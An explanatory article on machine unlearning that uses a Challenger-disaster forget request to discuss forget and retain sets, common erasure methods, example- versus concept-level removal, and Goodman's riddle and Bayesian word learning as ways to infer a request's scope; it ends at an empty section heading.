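# How Far a Few Forget Examples Should Generalize Inside a Model

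## What it means to make a trained model forget

Erasure, known in research as machine unlearning, is any change to a trained model meant to remove data, knowledge or behaviour it acquired in training. The target may be a person's address, the text of a novel, a harmful habit or a body of dangerous knowledge, and the rest of the model should work as before. Whoever requests the removal usually provides a few examples of the target, but these don't specify how much else the model should forget.

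### One request and its possible readings

Suppose a developer is told to make a language model forget three question-and-answer pairs about the Challenger disaster. The answers are that the space shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, that the accident happened in January 1986, and that seven astronauts died.

Forgetting the answer to a question should almost certainly include forgetting it when the question is paraphrased. If the model fails on the first question as written but still produces "73" when a user asks how long the shuttle had been in the air, few people would accept that it has forgotten anything. The same holds if it still answers when a user reverses the question and asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, or asks about the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses all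 these forms in a benchmark built partly on the Challenger topic.

The failed booster seal that caused the accident is a harder case, because none of the three pairs mentions it. Whether it should be forgotten depends on whether the developer wants the whole disaster gone or objects only to three particular statements. The same shuttle's first flight, in 1983, had no accident. The loss of Columbia in 2003 was the same kind of accident to a different shuttle, and it also killed seven people. Most developers would probably want to keep both. But a developer who wants a model to forget all spaceflight accidents could start from the same three pairs, and would want Columbia gone too.

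Some requests to forget are explicitly broader than others. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) separates requests to forget particular text sequences from requests to forget everything connected with an entity, which may be a person, a book or something as abstract as a bias. In practice, researchers usually convert the broad kind into the narrow kind by collecting samples about the entity, so the erasure method receives a set of examples either way.

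### Why there is no record to delete

In a database, the developer could delete the row on the Challenger without affecting the row on Columbia, but a language model doesn't store facts in separate rows. During training, software compares the model's prediction of the next word, or piece of a word, with the real one. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. Because each passage of text changes many weights and each weight reflects many passages, no single weight holds the number 73. The model produces that number only when many weights act together on a suitable question.

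The model also didn't learn the date of the Challenger disaster from one place. News reports, encyclopedias and schoolbooks all repeat it, and quite possibly none of them contains the developer's three pairs in the wording the developer received. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a toy dataset of shapes from which they remove two circles and a star. A model trained on the rest still predicts the two circles correctly because it can learn about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong because few stars remain. The Challenger disaster is like the circles. If three or even thirty sentences about it were left out, a model trained on everything else would still give the right date.

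That imaginary second model, trained again without the data to be removed, is the retraining reference, and researchers commonly measure success against it. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, call it the gold standard but observe that producing it usually costs too much when models are large and requests are frequent. Qiu and colleagues point out that outside auditors also lack access to proprietary training data. Even with unlimited money, somebody would have to decide which documents to leave out, which depends on whether the aim is to undo the three examples or to remove what they exemplify.

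### The basic vocabulary

The forget set consists of the examples the developer gives the erasure method to show what to remove, here the three pairs. The retain set contains examples of what to keep. The scope is everything the request is meant to remove, whether or not it appears in the forget set.

Under-removal means that someone can still draw in-scope knowledge or behaviour from the model, such as "73" in reply to a paraphrased question. Over-removal is a loss of knowledge or ability outside the scope. Peleg and colleagues call the two failures under-forgetting and over-forgetting. A near neighbour is an item that resembles the forget examples but lies just outside the scope. The shuttle's first flight is one on most readings of the request. The Columbia disaster is a near neighbour if the scope is the Challenger disaster, but it is in scope if the request covers all shuttle accidents.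 If the model can no longer answer questions about Columbia, that is over-removal under the narrower reading and the intended result under the broader one.

"Retain set" has two meanings. In the formal definitions it is all of the training data outside the forget set. In practice, developers of language models rarely work with all of the training data and use a much smaller sample instead. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that this sample typically has nothing to do with the target. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used general text from Wikipedia as their retain set when erasing hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. A news report on the failed booster seal that is not in the forget set is therefore retain data under the formal definition, but in ordinary practice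 it belongs to neither set.

### The forget-and-retain objective

Most erasure methods for language models take the finished model and train it a little further on a new objective with two parts. Pal and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\,\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)$$

θ is the model's weights, x is a question and y its answer, D_f is the forget set, D_r is the retain set, and 𝔼 is an average over the set. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model fails on a forget example in the way the developer wants. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model does well on a retain example, or behaves on it as it did before. The positive number λ sets how much weight the retain loss gets relative to the forget loss.

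At each step the software computes a small change to the weights that would lower the sum. The forget term changes the weights that help produce "73", which also changes other outputs that depend on those weights. The retain term pulls the weights back wherever this has harmed a retain example. If λ is too small, the damage can spread far beyond the forget examples, while too large a value barely lets the weights move, so the model keeps giving the old answers.

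The objective has no term at all for an input that appears in neither set. What happens to the booster seal or to Columbia depends on how much they have in common, inside the model, with the examples that do appear. For linear regression one can calculate this exactly. Zhao and colleagues do so for a method called gradient difference, which minimizes the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, so that a large ρ corresponds to a small λ. With a single forget example x_f, their formula for the gap between the erased model's output and the retraining reference's output on any other input x_a reduces to

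$$\text{gap}(x_a)=\frac{\rho}{n}\cdot\frac{k_{af}}{1-\frac{\rho}{n}k_{ff}}\cdot e_f\,,\qquad k_{af}=x_a^{\top}H_r^{-1}x_f$$

where n is the number of training examples and e_f is the error that the retraining reference makes on the forget example. The quantity k_af measures the overlap between the two inputs, and k_ff is the forget example's overlap with itself. (The formula holds as long as ρk_ff/n stays below 1.) The matrix H_r comes from the retain data and is large along features that those data cover well, so its inverse shrinks any overlap along such features and leaves the remaining overlap large. An input that shares features with the forget example therefore moves along with it, unless the retain data hold those features in place. For a paraphrase the developer wants that movement, and for the Columbia disaster probably not, but k_af is a measure of resemblance only and cannot separate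 the two cases. A language model is far from linear, and Zhao and colleagues extend the analysis to nonlinear models only by local approximation, so the formula is better as a guide to the mechanism than as a forecast.

### Four common methods

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent, used in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022), raises the ordinary training loss on the target text instead of lowering it. This loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so it has no upper limit. Even after the probability of "73" has dropped to one in a million, the loss can still grow if the probability falls to one in a billion, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the steps need not get smaller. Unless the developer stops in time, the weights drift until the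 model produces repeated words or gibberish. Gradient difference adds a retain loss to gradient ascent to limit this drift.

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow this drift. They adapted it from a training method that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected one. The forget loss for each example is

$$\ell_f=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

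where π_θ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a factor which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β set to 1, the factor is about 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. With a retain loss added, the model tends to be left with fluent sentences of the right form and the wrong content, for example that the shuttle broke apart after 40 seconds. Peleg and colleagues object that nobody controls what the model invents in place of the old answer, which can do harm when the question concerns a real person.

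Representation misdirection (RMU) changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes from the text. In the form that Pal and colleagues give, RMU pushes the activations for forget text at one chosen layer towards a random vector multiplied by a constant, while a retain loss keeps the activations for retain text close to those of the original model. The constant sets the size of the push, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that adjusts it to the size of the activations. The later layers then receive little usable information, and since RMU supplies no substitute answer, the output can be nonsense. One model that Peleg and colleagues treated with RMU responded to a spelling question about "Challenger" by repeating the word "Answer".

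Refusal training teaches the model to decline questions about what it is meant to forget. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) kept each question in the forget set, replaced its answer with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants, and trained on the result. Peleg and colleagues took their refusal wording from the model's own replies to unanswerable questions, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a certain morning in 1863. The output is readable and makes no false claim about the shuttle. However, the model may also refuse questions it should answer, and Zhang and colleagues describe models that profess ignorance in reply to commonsense questions. Li and colleagues also point out that a model that declines to answer may still hold the knowledge.

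Which of these outputs counts as success depends on the standard used. A model never trained on text about the Challenger disaster would probably guess a number, so NPO's wrong answers may come closest to the retraining reference. A developer who worries about false statements will still prefer the refusal.

### From deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly", as quoted by Triantafillou and colleagues. Much of the early motive came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people rights to have personal data deleted, and a model trained on such data may reproduce it. Jang and colleagues cite Iruda, a Korean chatbot that drew a lawsuit in 2021 after generating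 the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. Jang and colleagues proposed gradient ascent because existing privacy methods, which clean the data or limit each record's influence during training, would require a new training run for every deletion request. In a case like Iruda's, the request covers little beyond the examples themselves, such as a particular address or account number.

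Researchers then broadened their aims. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, and others tried to remove artistic styles, toxic language and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted. A publisher can easily supply the seven novels, but a model trained on the web has also learned from reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction.

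Li and colleagues wanted to make models forget knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. They aimed to remove expert-level virology while keeping general biology, and warned that a developer who misspecifies the target will delete too little or too much. Because nobody can list every sentence that might help an attacker, they looked for methods that generalize, and described the task as "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples".

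## Removing the examples or removing what they exemplify

Researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks, undoing the influence of a few examples and removing the whole kind of data those examples represent. In April 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues proposed calling the first task "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the second. The names follow the older distinction between training, which fits a model to a finite set of examples, and learning, which means the model also does well on new examples from the same source. Unlearning in this sense therefore has to extend to examples that were not provided. The terms "example-level removal" and "concept-level removal" are easier to keep apart.

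### Two reference models

Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. An erasure method U takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and returns a changed model. The two targets are

$$\text{example-level:}\quad U(A(D),S,D)\;\approx\;A(D\setminus S)$$

$$\text{concept-level:}\quad U(A(D),S,D)\;\approx\;A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}}),\qquad S\subseteq S^{\text{full}}$$

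where S^full contains every training example that carries the concept or behaviour in question. If S is three passages about the Challenger disaster, S^full might be every passage about it in the training data. The left-hand sides are identical. The method gets the same inputs in both cases, and nothing in them shows which of the two models it should approximate, so the developer has to build that choice into the method.

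The sign ≈ stands for indistinguishability. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and every repetition gives a slightly different model. The comparison is therefore between two populations of models, those that come out of the erasure method and those that come out of retraining. They are indistinguishable if an observer who receives one model can hardly do better than guess which population it came from. In the usual formal version, for any set R of possible models,

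$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. If 20% of retrained models give a certain answer, at most about 22.2% of the erased models may give it. For concept-level removal, Triantafillou and colleagues leave the exact measure of closeness open and call their definition a sketch.

### How much depends on one example

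How far apart the two targets lie depends on what the model would have known without the forget examples. The memorization score, which the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman introduced, measures this for a single example with input x_i and label y_i:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Suppose a classifier labels one photograph of a cat correctly in 98% of the training runs that include the photograph and in 96% of the runs that leave it out. The score is the difference, 0.02. Example-level removal should lower accuracy on the photograph to 96%, which is so close to the existing model's 98% that the developer can leave the model unchanged. The reference model for concept-level removal is trained without any pictures labelled "cat". It will probably label the animal a dog, so concept-level removal should lower accuracy to near zero.

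Triantafillou and colleagues contrast this with a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". A model can learn to answer "chair" for that picture, but hardly any model trained without it would. The score is therefore close to 1, and example-level removal has to change the answer.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested the effect of memorization on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They sorted the training images by memorization score and took forget sets of 3,000 images with low, middle and high scores. After unlearning, they compared each model's accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images with the accuracy of a model retrained without the forget set. For the least memorized images, the original model already came close to the retrained one before any unlearning. Methods that teach the model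 wrong labels for the forget set did badly on these images because they pushed accuracy below the retrained model's. This is over-removal by the example-level standard, but a developer who wanted to remove the whole class might count it as progress.

In another test, the same researchers combined 1,000 images from each group. They applied no method to the least memorized images and a different method to each of the other two groups. This approach scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 means the same accuracies as retraining. The best of four methods applied to all 3,000 images at once scored 0.849.

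Cross-influence is the corresponding measure for the effect of one training example i on the prediction for a different example j:

$$\text{xinf}(i,j)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j]$$

A high memorization score doesn't imply high cross-influence. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that models memorize useless or mislabelled examples as well as rare but informative ones, and that only the informative ones help with predictions on other examples. A model can therefore forget the mislabelled cat without affecting its other predictions. But if a forget example is the model's only picture of a rare breed, removing that picture's influence also harms predictions for other animals of that breed.

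In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated how strongly models memorize each training image and how much that image affects predictions on test images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points, and these pairs involved only 2.92% of the test images. A single photograph therefore seldom has a strong effect on the prediction for another, so example-level removal of one photograph should usually change little else.

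### Where the two targets differ and where they meet

In the toy dataset of shapes, example-level removal of the two circles and the star makes the model get only the star wrong. For concept-level removal, Triantafillou and colleagues take the concept to be "being a circle or a star". They assume that a model trained without any such shape would get all circles and stars wrong and everything else right. Concept-level removal must then change the model's answers on all three forget examples and on every circle and star outside the forget set.

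Models trained with differential privacy show the gap even more clearly. In such training, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. The same inequality defines example-level removal, so the developer doesn't need to do anything to remove one record. But the model may still recognize circles perfectly because it learned from thousands of them, and concept-level removal would require a large change. The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows, since k records turn ε into kε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one record and about 22,000 for a hundred, which is too loose to be useful.

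The two targets are the same when S already contains every training example of the concept. If a home address appears only in one chat log, deleting the log's influence deletes the address. Triantafillou and colleagues say the targets would also be the same if removing the examples in S made the concept collapse entirely, but that this will not happen in practice. A rare concept can come close to collapsing, as the star suggests.

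Low memorization scores can mislead when the forget set S is large. Triantafillou and colleagues write that if S contains only examples with very low scores, leaving the model unchanged solves example-level removal. But each score measures the effect of removing only one example. Suppose S contains all 5,000 cat photographs in a dataset. Each may score 0.02 because the other 4,999 make up for its absence, yet a model trained without any of them won't recognize cats. The rule therefore holds only if enough similar examples remain in the training data.

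### Whether the distinction holds up

Researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning", but Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these labels confuse a method's input with its effect. A developer always supplies data, even to remove a concept, and the model may then lose the whole concept, lose one prediction or not change at all. Naming the reference model avoids this confusion.

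However, they overstate their case when they say that nobody had yet drawn the distinction. Some months earlier, *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) had separated data-level from knowledge-level removal, defining the latter as erasing all knowledge and behaviour that a model could learn or derive from the forget set. Taken literally, that would include any English grammar a model could learn from a novel. S^full gives a clearer target, because a model trained without one novel and everything written about it would still learn grammar from other books.

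The definitions are harder to apply when the forget set was never in the training data. Developers of language models often write their own examples, such as the three question-and-answer pairs about the Challenger. Removing absent examples from D leaves D unchanged, so example-level removal requires nothing. The concept-level definition doesn't apply as written, because it takes S to be part of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest dropping that condition. The examples then only describe the concept, and S^full consists of whatever the training data contains about it.

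This repair works only if the model already has the knowledge. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, using the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark to control exactly what the model had learned. For each of 20 authors, they taught the model ten facts, selected five of these for removal, and held back another five. After 60 steps of gradient ascent on the facts selected for removal, the probability of correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. When the forget set also included the facts the model had never seen, it fell to 0.412. Adding them barely improved forgetting, as the probability of the facts selected for removal ended at 0.292 instead of 0.312. Gradient ascent without a retain loss does damage in any case, but more than a third of the damage with the larger forget set came from trying to erase facts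 the model had never learned.

General abilities cause a different problem. An image model learns to detect edges from nearly every photograph it sees, so the ability doesn't come from any particular subset of the data, and retraining without any of those photographs would leave no useful model for comparison. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore restrict their definition to concepts with a well-defined S^full.

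Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, avoid listing S^full by describing the unwanted and the wanted data as two probability distributions, p₁ and p₂. They look for an edited data distribution p that satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p)\ge\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p)\le\varepsilon$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is large when p predicts data from the other distribution badly. Here α is the required amount of removal and ε the permitted harm to the data worth keeping. For two bell curves of equal width, with K = KL(p₁‖p₂), the least harm that goes with a removal level α ≥ K is

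$$\varepsilon=\left(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{K}\right)^2$$

Removal up to K causes no harm, because p can equal p₂, but removal of 4K causes harm of K. When the unwanted data closely resemble the wanted data, K is small, so little can be removed without harm. The approach needs samples from both distributions and a model retrained on the edited data, so it doesn't help with edge detection, because nobody could collect a separate p₁ for it.

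### Deleting data or setting a policy

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) divide the field differently in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning". In dataset-defined deletion, someone specifies exactly which training data to remove, and success means matching a model retrained without it. In policy-defined behaviour control, someone decides what the model should or shouldn't do, for example that it shouldn't help build a bomb. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for dataset-defined deletion, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, so the two papers give "unlearning" nearly opposite meanings.

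Triantafillou and colleagues count the removal of hazardous knowledge in the WMDP benchmark as unlearning, while Yoon and colleagues call it capability suppression because it doesn't target a defined part of the training data. "Capability suppression" fits what the WMDP researchers measured, which was lower accuracy on test questions. It also fits the common erasure methods, which Yoon and colleagues class as output suppression (gradient ascent and NPO), obfuscation (RMU) or refusal ("I don't know" training) because none of them guarantees a result close to retraining.

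The disagreement about concepts is smaller than the names suggest. Yoon and colleagues point out that a developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. Forgetting Stephen King might cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films. Once somebody has made such a decision and can sort the training data by it, S^full is a specific dataset and retraining without it is a definite reference. Removing a concept then means choosing a policy and deleting the data it covers. If nobody can sort the data, the developer can still choose a policy but can't identify what to delete.

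Deleting a named dataset can also have very broad effects. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. Suppose this training raises the share of new problems the model solves from 40% to 60%. Example-level removal must bring the share back to 40%, including on problems that resemble none of the deleted ones. A model that merely refuses the forget-set questions would look successful but keep the whole gain. Because this forget set has high cross-influence, removing "only the examples" also removes a general skill.

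Yoon and colleagues would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as qualified terms if authors stated a guarantee and baseline for each. Doing so would also address most of Triantafillou and colleagues' complaint about such labels.

### Doubts about the retraining reference

Both papers measure deletion against retraining. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) reject that standard in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They say people should prefer a model that trained on someone's data but comes with a guarantee against revealing private facts about that person over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts.

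They also argue that tiny differences in weights can produce large differences in output. This counts against methods that only bring the weights numerically close to those of a retrained model. It is a weaker objection to indistinguishability, because the set R in the definition can be the set of models that reveal a certain address. If 1% of retrained models reveal it, the definition allows hardly more than 1% of erased models to reveal it.

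Their more serious complaint is that the retrained model may also reveal the address, for instance because another web page contains it. Yoon and colleagues reply that deletion means removing the influence of particular data, and doesn't guarantee that the model will withhold the information. *DUSK*, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, requires that knowledge shared with the retain set be preserved. Yoon and colleagues are right about the definition of deletion, but their reply won't satisfy a person whose address is still available. A guarantee on outputs would serve that person better, though somebody still has to choose which queries it should cover. The statistical guarantees that Alkhatib and colleagues favour hold for queries that resemble the ones used to calibrate them.

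*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive the trained model and the forget set but none of the remaining data. One example is a simple learner that stores the smallest number labelled positive. It stores 3 whether its positive examples are 3, 4 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. If a user then asks it to forget the 3, retraining would give 4 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the method receives the same model and the same request in both. Without the remaining data, even the example-level target can therefore be impossible to reach, unless the model has memorized more than it needs for its ordinary task.

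*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a danger to people who never asked for deletion. For some tasks, an attacker who controls a few people in a dataset can reconstruct nearly all of it. The attack is possible under any definition of successful unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies.

### The comparison with model editing

Model editing changes a fact in a trained model, and researchers in that field have long tested how far a change should generalize. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The edited model should also answer "Rome" when a user asks where to find the landmark known as the Eiffel Tower.

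*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes the standard tests for CounterFact, a collection of such altered facts. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the old answer is still more probable. For example, after the Eiffel Tower edit, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

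Specificity can be a much easier test when the prompts are less closely related to the edit. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) gives the example of an edit that changes Superman's fictional universe, and checks specificity by asking who holds baseball's home run record. A model could pass this check even if the edit had also changed Batman's universe.

The generalization test in editing covers rewordings of a single fact, and concept-level removal may require more than that. The test also doesn't specify what should happen to the fact's consequences. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Edits are also easier to test than erasures, because the editor supplies the new answer and can look for it in the output. An erasure has no prescribed answer,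 and the definitions based on retraining compare populations of models instead of individual replies.

SERAC, an editing system from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), uses a separate component to determine the scope of each edit. It stores a list of edits alongside an unchanged model. For each new input, a scope classifier estimates the probability that the input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If it finds a match, a second model answers using the most probable edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. The old fact remains in the original model's weights, but a developer can run the classifier on a question about the Louvre to see whether the edit would apply to it.

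## Why a few examples leave the scope open

Triantafillou and colleagues define concept-level removal in terms of S^full, the set of all training examples that carry the concept. They acknowledge that a forget set smaller than S^full "doesn't uniquely specify" the behaviour to remove. For example, a developer who receives three question-and-answer pairs about the Challenger disaster has to infer S^full from them, but many different sets contain all three. The developer still could not determine which set is S^full with access to the remaining data, which Radić and colleagues found can be essential even for example-level removal.

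### How many scopes fit the same examples

Some of the candidate scopes are nested. From narrowest to broadest, they are the three pairs themselves, the facts about the disaster, the facts about the shuttle Challenger, and the history of spaceflight. Other candidates only partly overlap. Shuttle accidents and facts about Challenger both include the disaster, but the loss of Columbia falls only under shuttle accidents and Challenger's first flight only under facts about Challenger. All three answers are also numbers or dates, so the pairs would equally fit a request to remove numerical facts about spaceflight.

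A few examples by themselves leave many scopes possible. Suppose a model knows N separate facts and the forget set names n of them. If the scope could be any set of facts that contains those n, there are 2^(N−n) possible scopes. With three facts in the forget set and only 20 others, that makes 1,048,576. The failed booster seal is in exactly half of these, and so is Columbia. A fourth example halves the number of possible scopes, but each fact still outside the forget set is in half of those that remain. The developer therefore needs some other reason to think one scope more plausible than another.

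### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this argument its best-known form in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, every emerald examined before some time t is green. He calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore both green and grue. But expecting an emerald first examined after t to be grue means expecting it to be blue rather than green.

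The same emeralds can support a prediction about anything, given a suitable word. Goodman's "emerose" applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, so by the same reasoning roses examined after t will be blue. Goodman only illustrated this general claim, but Becker (1977) argued for it in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*.

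Goodman's riddle covers more than predictions about the future. He describes the general problem as "projecting from any set of cases to others", which is also what a developer does with a forget set. A grue-like scope would contain every Challenger fact on the developer's list and every Columbia fact not on it. All three pairs fit this scope, but an erasure that followed it would remove the facts about Columbia and keep the one about Challenger's booster seal, which isn't on the list.

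Goodman argues that we can't exclude "grue" just because its definition mentions a particular time, and the same argument applies to excluding this odd scope because it mentions a particular list. He defines "bleen" as blue if examined before t and green otherwise, the reverse of "grue". For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a time in its definition, since it means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution is that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that this makes sound generalization depend on the language people have used to describe the world.

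Goodman's solution excludes the scope that mixes Challenger with Columbia, since nobody sorts facts that way. But it doesn't help the developer choose among "the Challenger disaster", "the shuttle Challenger" and "shuttle accidents", because all are familiar categories and the three pairs fit each of them.

### Weighing scopes by size

Children face a similar choice when they learn words. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian named Max runs past. The word could refer to Max, Dalmatians, dogs or animals. It could even refer to dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later. Yet children of two or three usually work out roughly what such words cover from a few examples, without anyone telling them what the words don't cover.

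Now suppose an adult points to four Dalmatians in turn and calls each one a "fep". The last three eliminate no meaning that the first left open, since all four are dogs and animals as well as Dalmatians. But if "fep" meant any dog, it would be a strange coincidence for all four examples to be Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum express this with Bayes' rule:

$$p(h\mid X)\;\propto\;p(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

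Here h is a candidate category, |h| is the number of things in it, and X is the set of n examples. The prior p(h) is how plausible the category was before the examples, and the posterior p(h|X) is how plausible it is after them. The formula assumes that someone draws each example independently and at random from the true category. If that category is h, the chance of drawing a particular member is 1/|h|, and the chance of drawing all n examples is (1/|h|)^n. A category that is missing one or more of the examples gets a posterior of zero. Among the rest, the formula favors smaller categories, a preference Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle.

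To judge whether a new object y is also a fep, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the categories that contain it:

$$p(y\in C\mid X)=\sum_{h\,\ni\, y}p(h\mid X)$$

The size principle can't replace the prior. Xu and Tenenbaum note that if every possible set of objects were equally plausible in advance, the set containing only the examples would always be the best candidate. They therefore gave most sets a prior of zero and kept only categories from a tree of nested kinds, which they built from people's similarity ratings of the objects. This excludes categories like "grue" by assumption, so Goodman's riddle remains unsolved.

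### The word-learning experiments

In Xu and Tenenbaum's first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet who spoke another language pick out objects. The students saw photographs of one or three objects with a made-up name, such as "fep", and then chose the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. One example was a Dalmatian, and the 24 photographs included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. The vegetables and vehicles followed the same pattern.

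After one example, the students chose 96% of the closest matches (such as other Dalmatians), 76% of the next closest (other dogs) and 9% of the more distant ones (other animals). After three nearly identical examples, they chose 95%, 16% and 1%. When the three examples were as varied as a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, they chose 91% of the next closest matches and 4% of the more distant ones. When the examples were as varied as a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they chose 87% of the more distant matches.

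Another experiment tested whether repetition has the same effect as new examples. Some three- and four-year-olds heard the experimenter name one object three times, while others heard her name three similar objects once each. The first group extended the word to 40% of the objects at the level of other dogs, and the second group to 6%. By the same logic, three paraphrases of the question about the 73 seconds should count as one example in the forget set.

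The experiments used familiar kinds of objects, and children extended a word from a single example much less readily than adults did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have learned from long experience to expect a new word to name a kind like "dog". Two developers with different experience of deletion requests could also start with different expectations and interpret the same three pairs differently.

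### The Challenger request in numbers

Xu and Tenenbaum's theory is about words, so applying it to erasure is an extrapolation. Triantafillou and colleagues go only as far as suggesting that new erasure methods might draw on algorithms for learning from few examples. But a developer who reads a forget set is also trying to infer a category from a few of its members, so the same calculation applies if the assumptions hold.

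Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 25 facts about the disaster and 250 about the shuttle, including those 25. Before seeing any examples, the developer thinks the request is 1,000 times more likely to cover the whole shuttle than only the disaster, perhaps because earlier requests nearly always concerned whole topics. After n examples, all about the disaster, the odds are

$$\frac{p(\text{disaster}\mid X)}{p(\text{shuttle}\mid X)}=\frac{1}{1000}\times\left(\frac{250}{25}\right)^{n}$$

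The odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shuttle, and each example divides them by 10. After three examples they are even, and after a fourth the disaster is 10 times more likely than the shuttle.

If these are the only two candidates, the booster seal should be forgotten either way, because it belongs to both. The shuttle's first flight belongs only to the broader one, so the probability that it is in scope is one half after three examples and 1 in 11 after four. The developer can therefore be sure about one fact while still quite unsure about the scope as a whole.

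The result depends heavily on the sizes. If the developer counts 125 facts about the shuttle instead of 250, each example multiplies the odds by 5 instead of 10. Three examples then leave the shuttle ahead by 8 to 1. Nobody has a standard way to count facts, and "the seal failed in cold weather" could be one fact or two. The answer again depends partly on how someone describes the subject, as it did for Goodman.

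The most literal candidate is a scope that contains only the three facts. The size principle favours it over the whole disaster by (25/3)³, or about 579 to 1, so the developer should remove the booster seal only if the prior favours the disaster strongly enough to outweigh that. It often will, since few people think of exactly those three facts as a category. But someone who objects to three particular statements does have exactly those in mind, and the developer can't learn this from the statements.

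### How one example can rule out a scope

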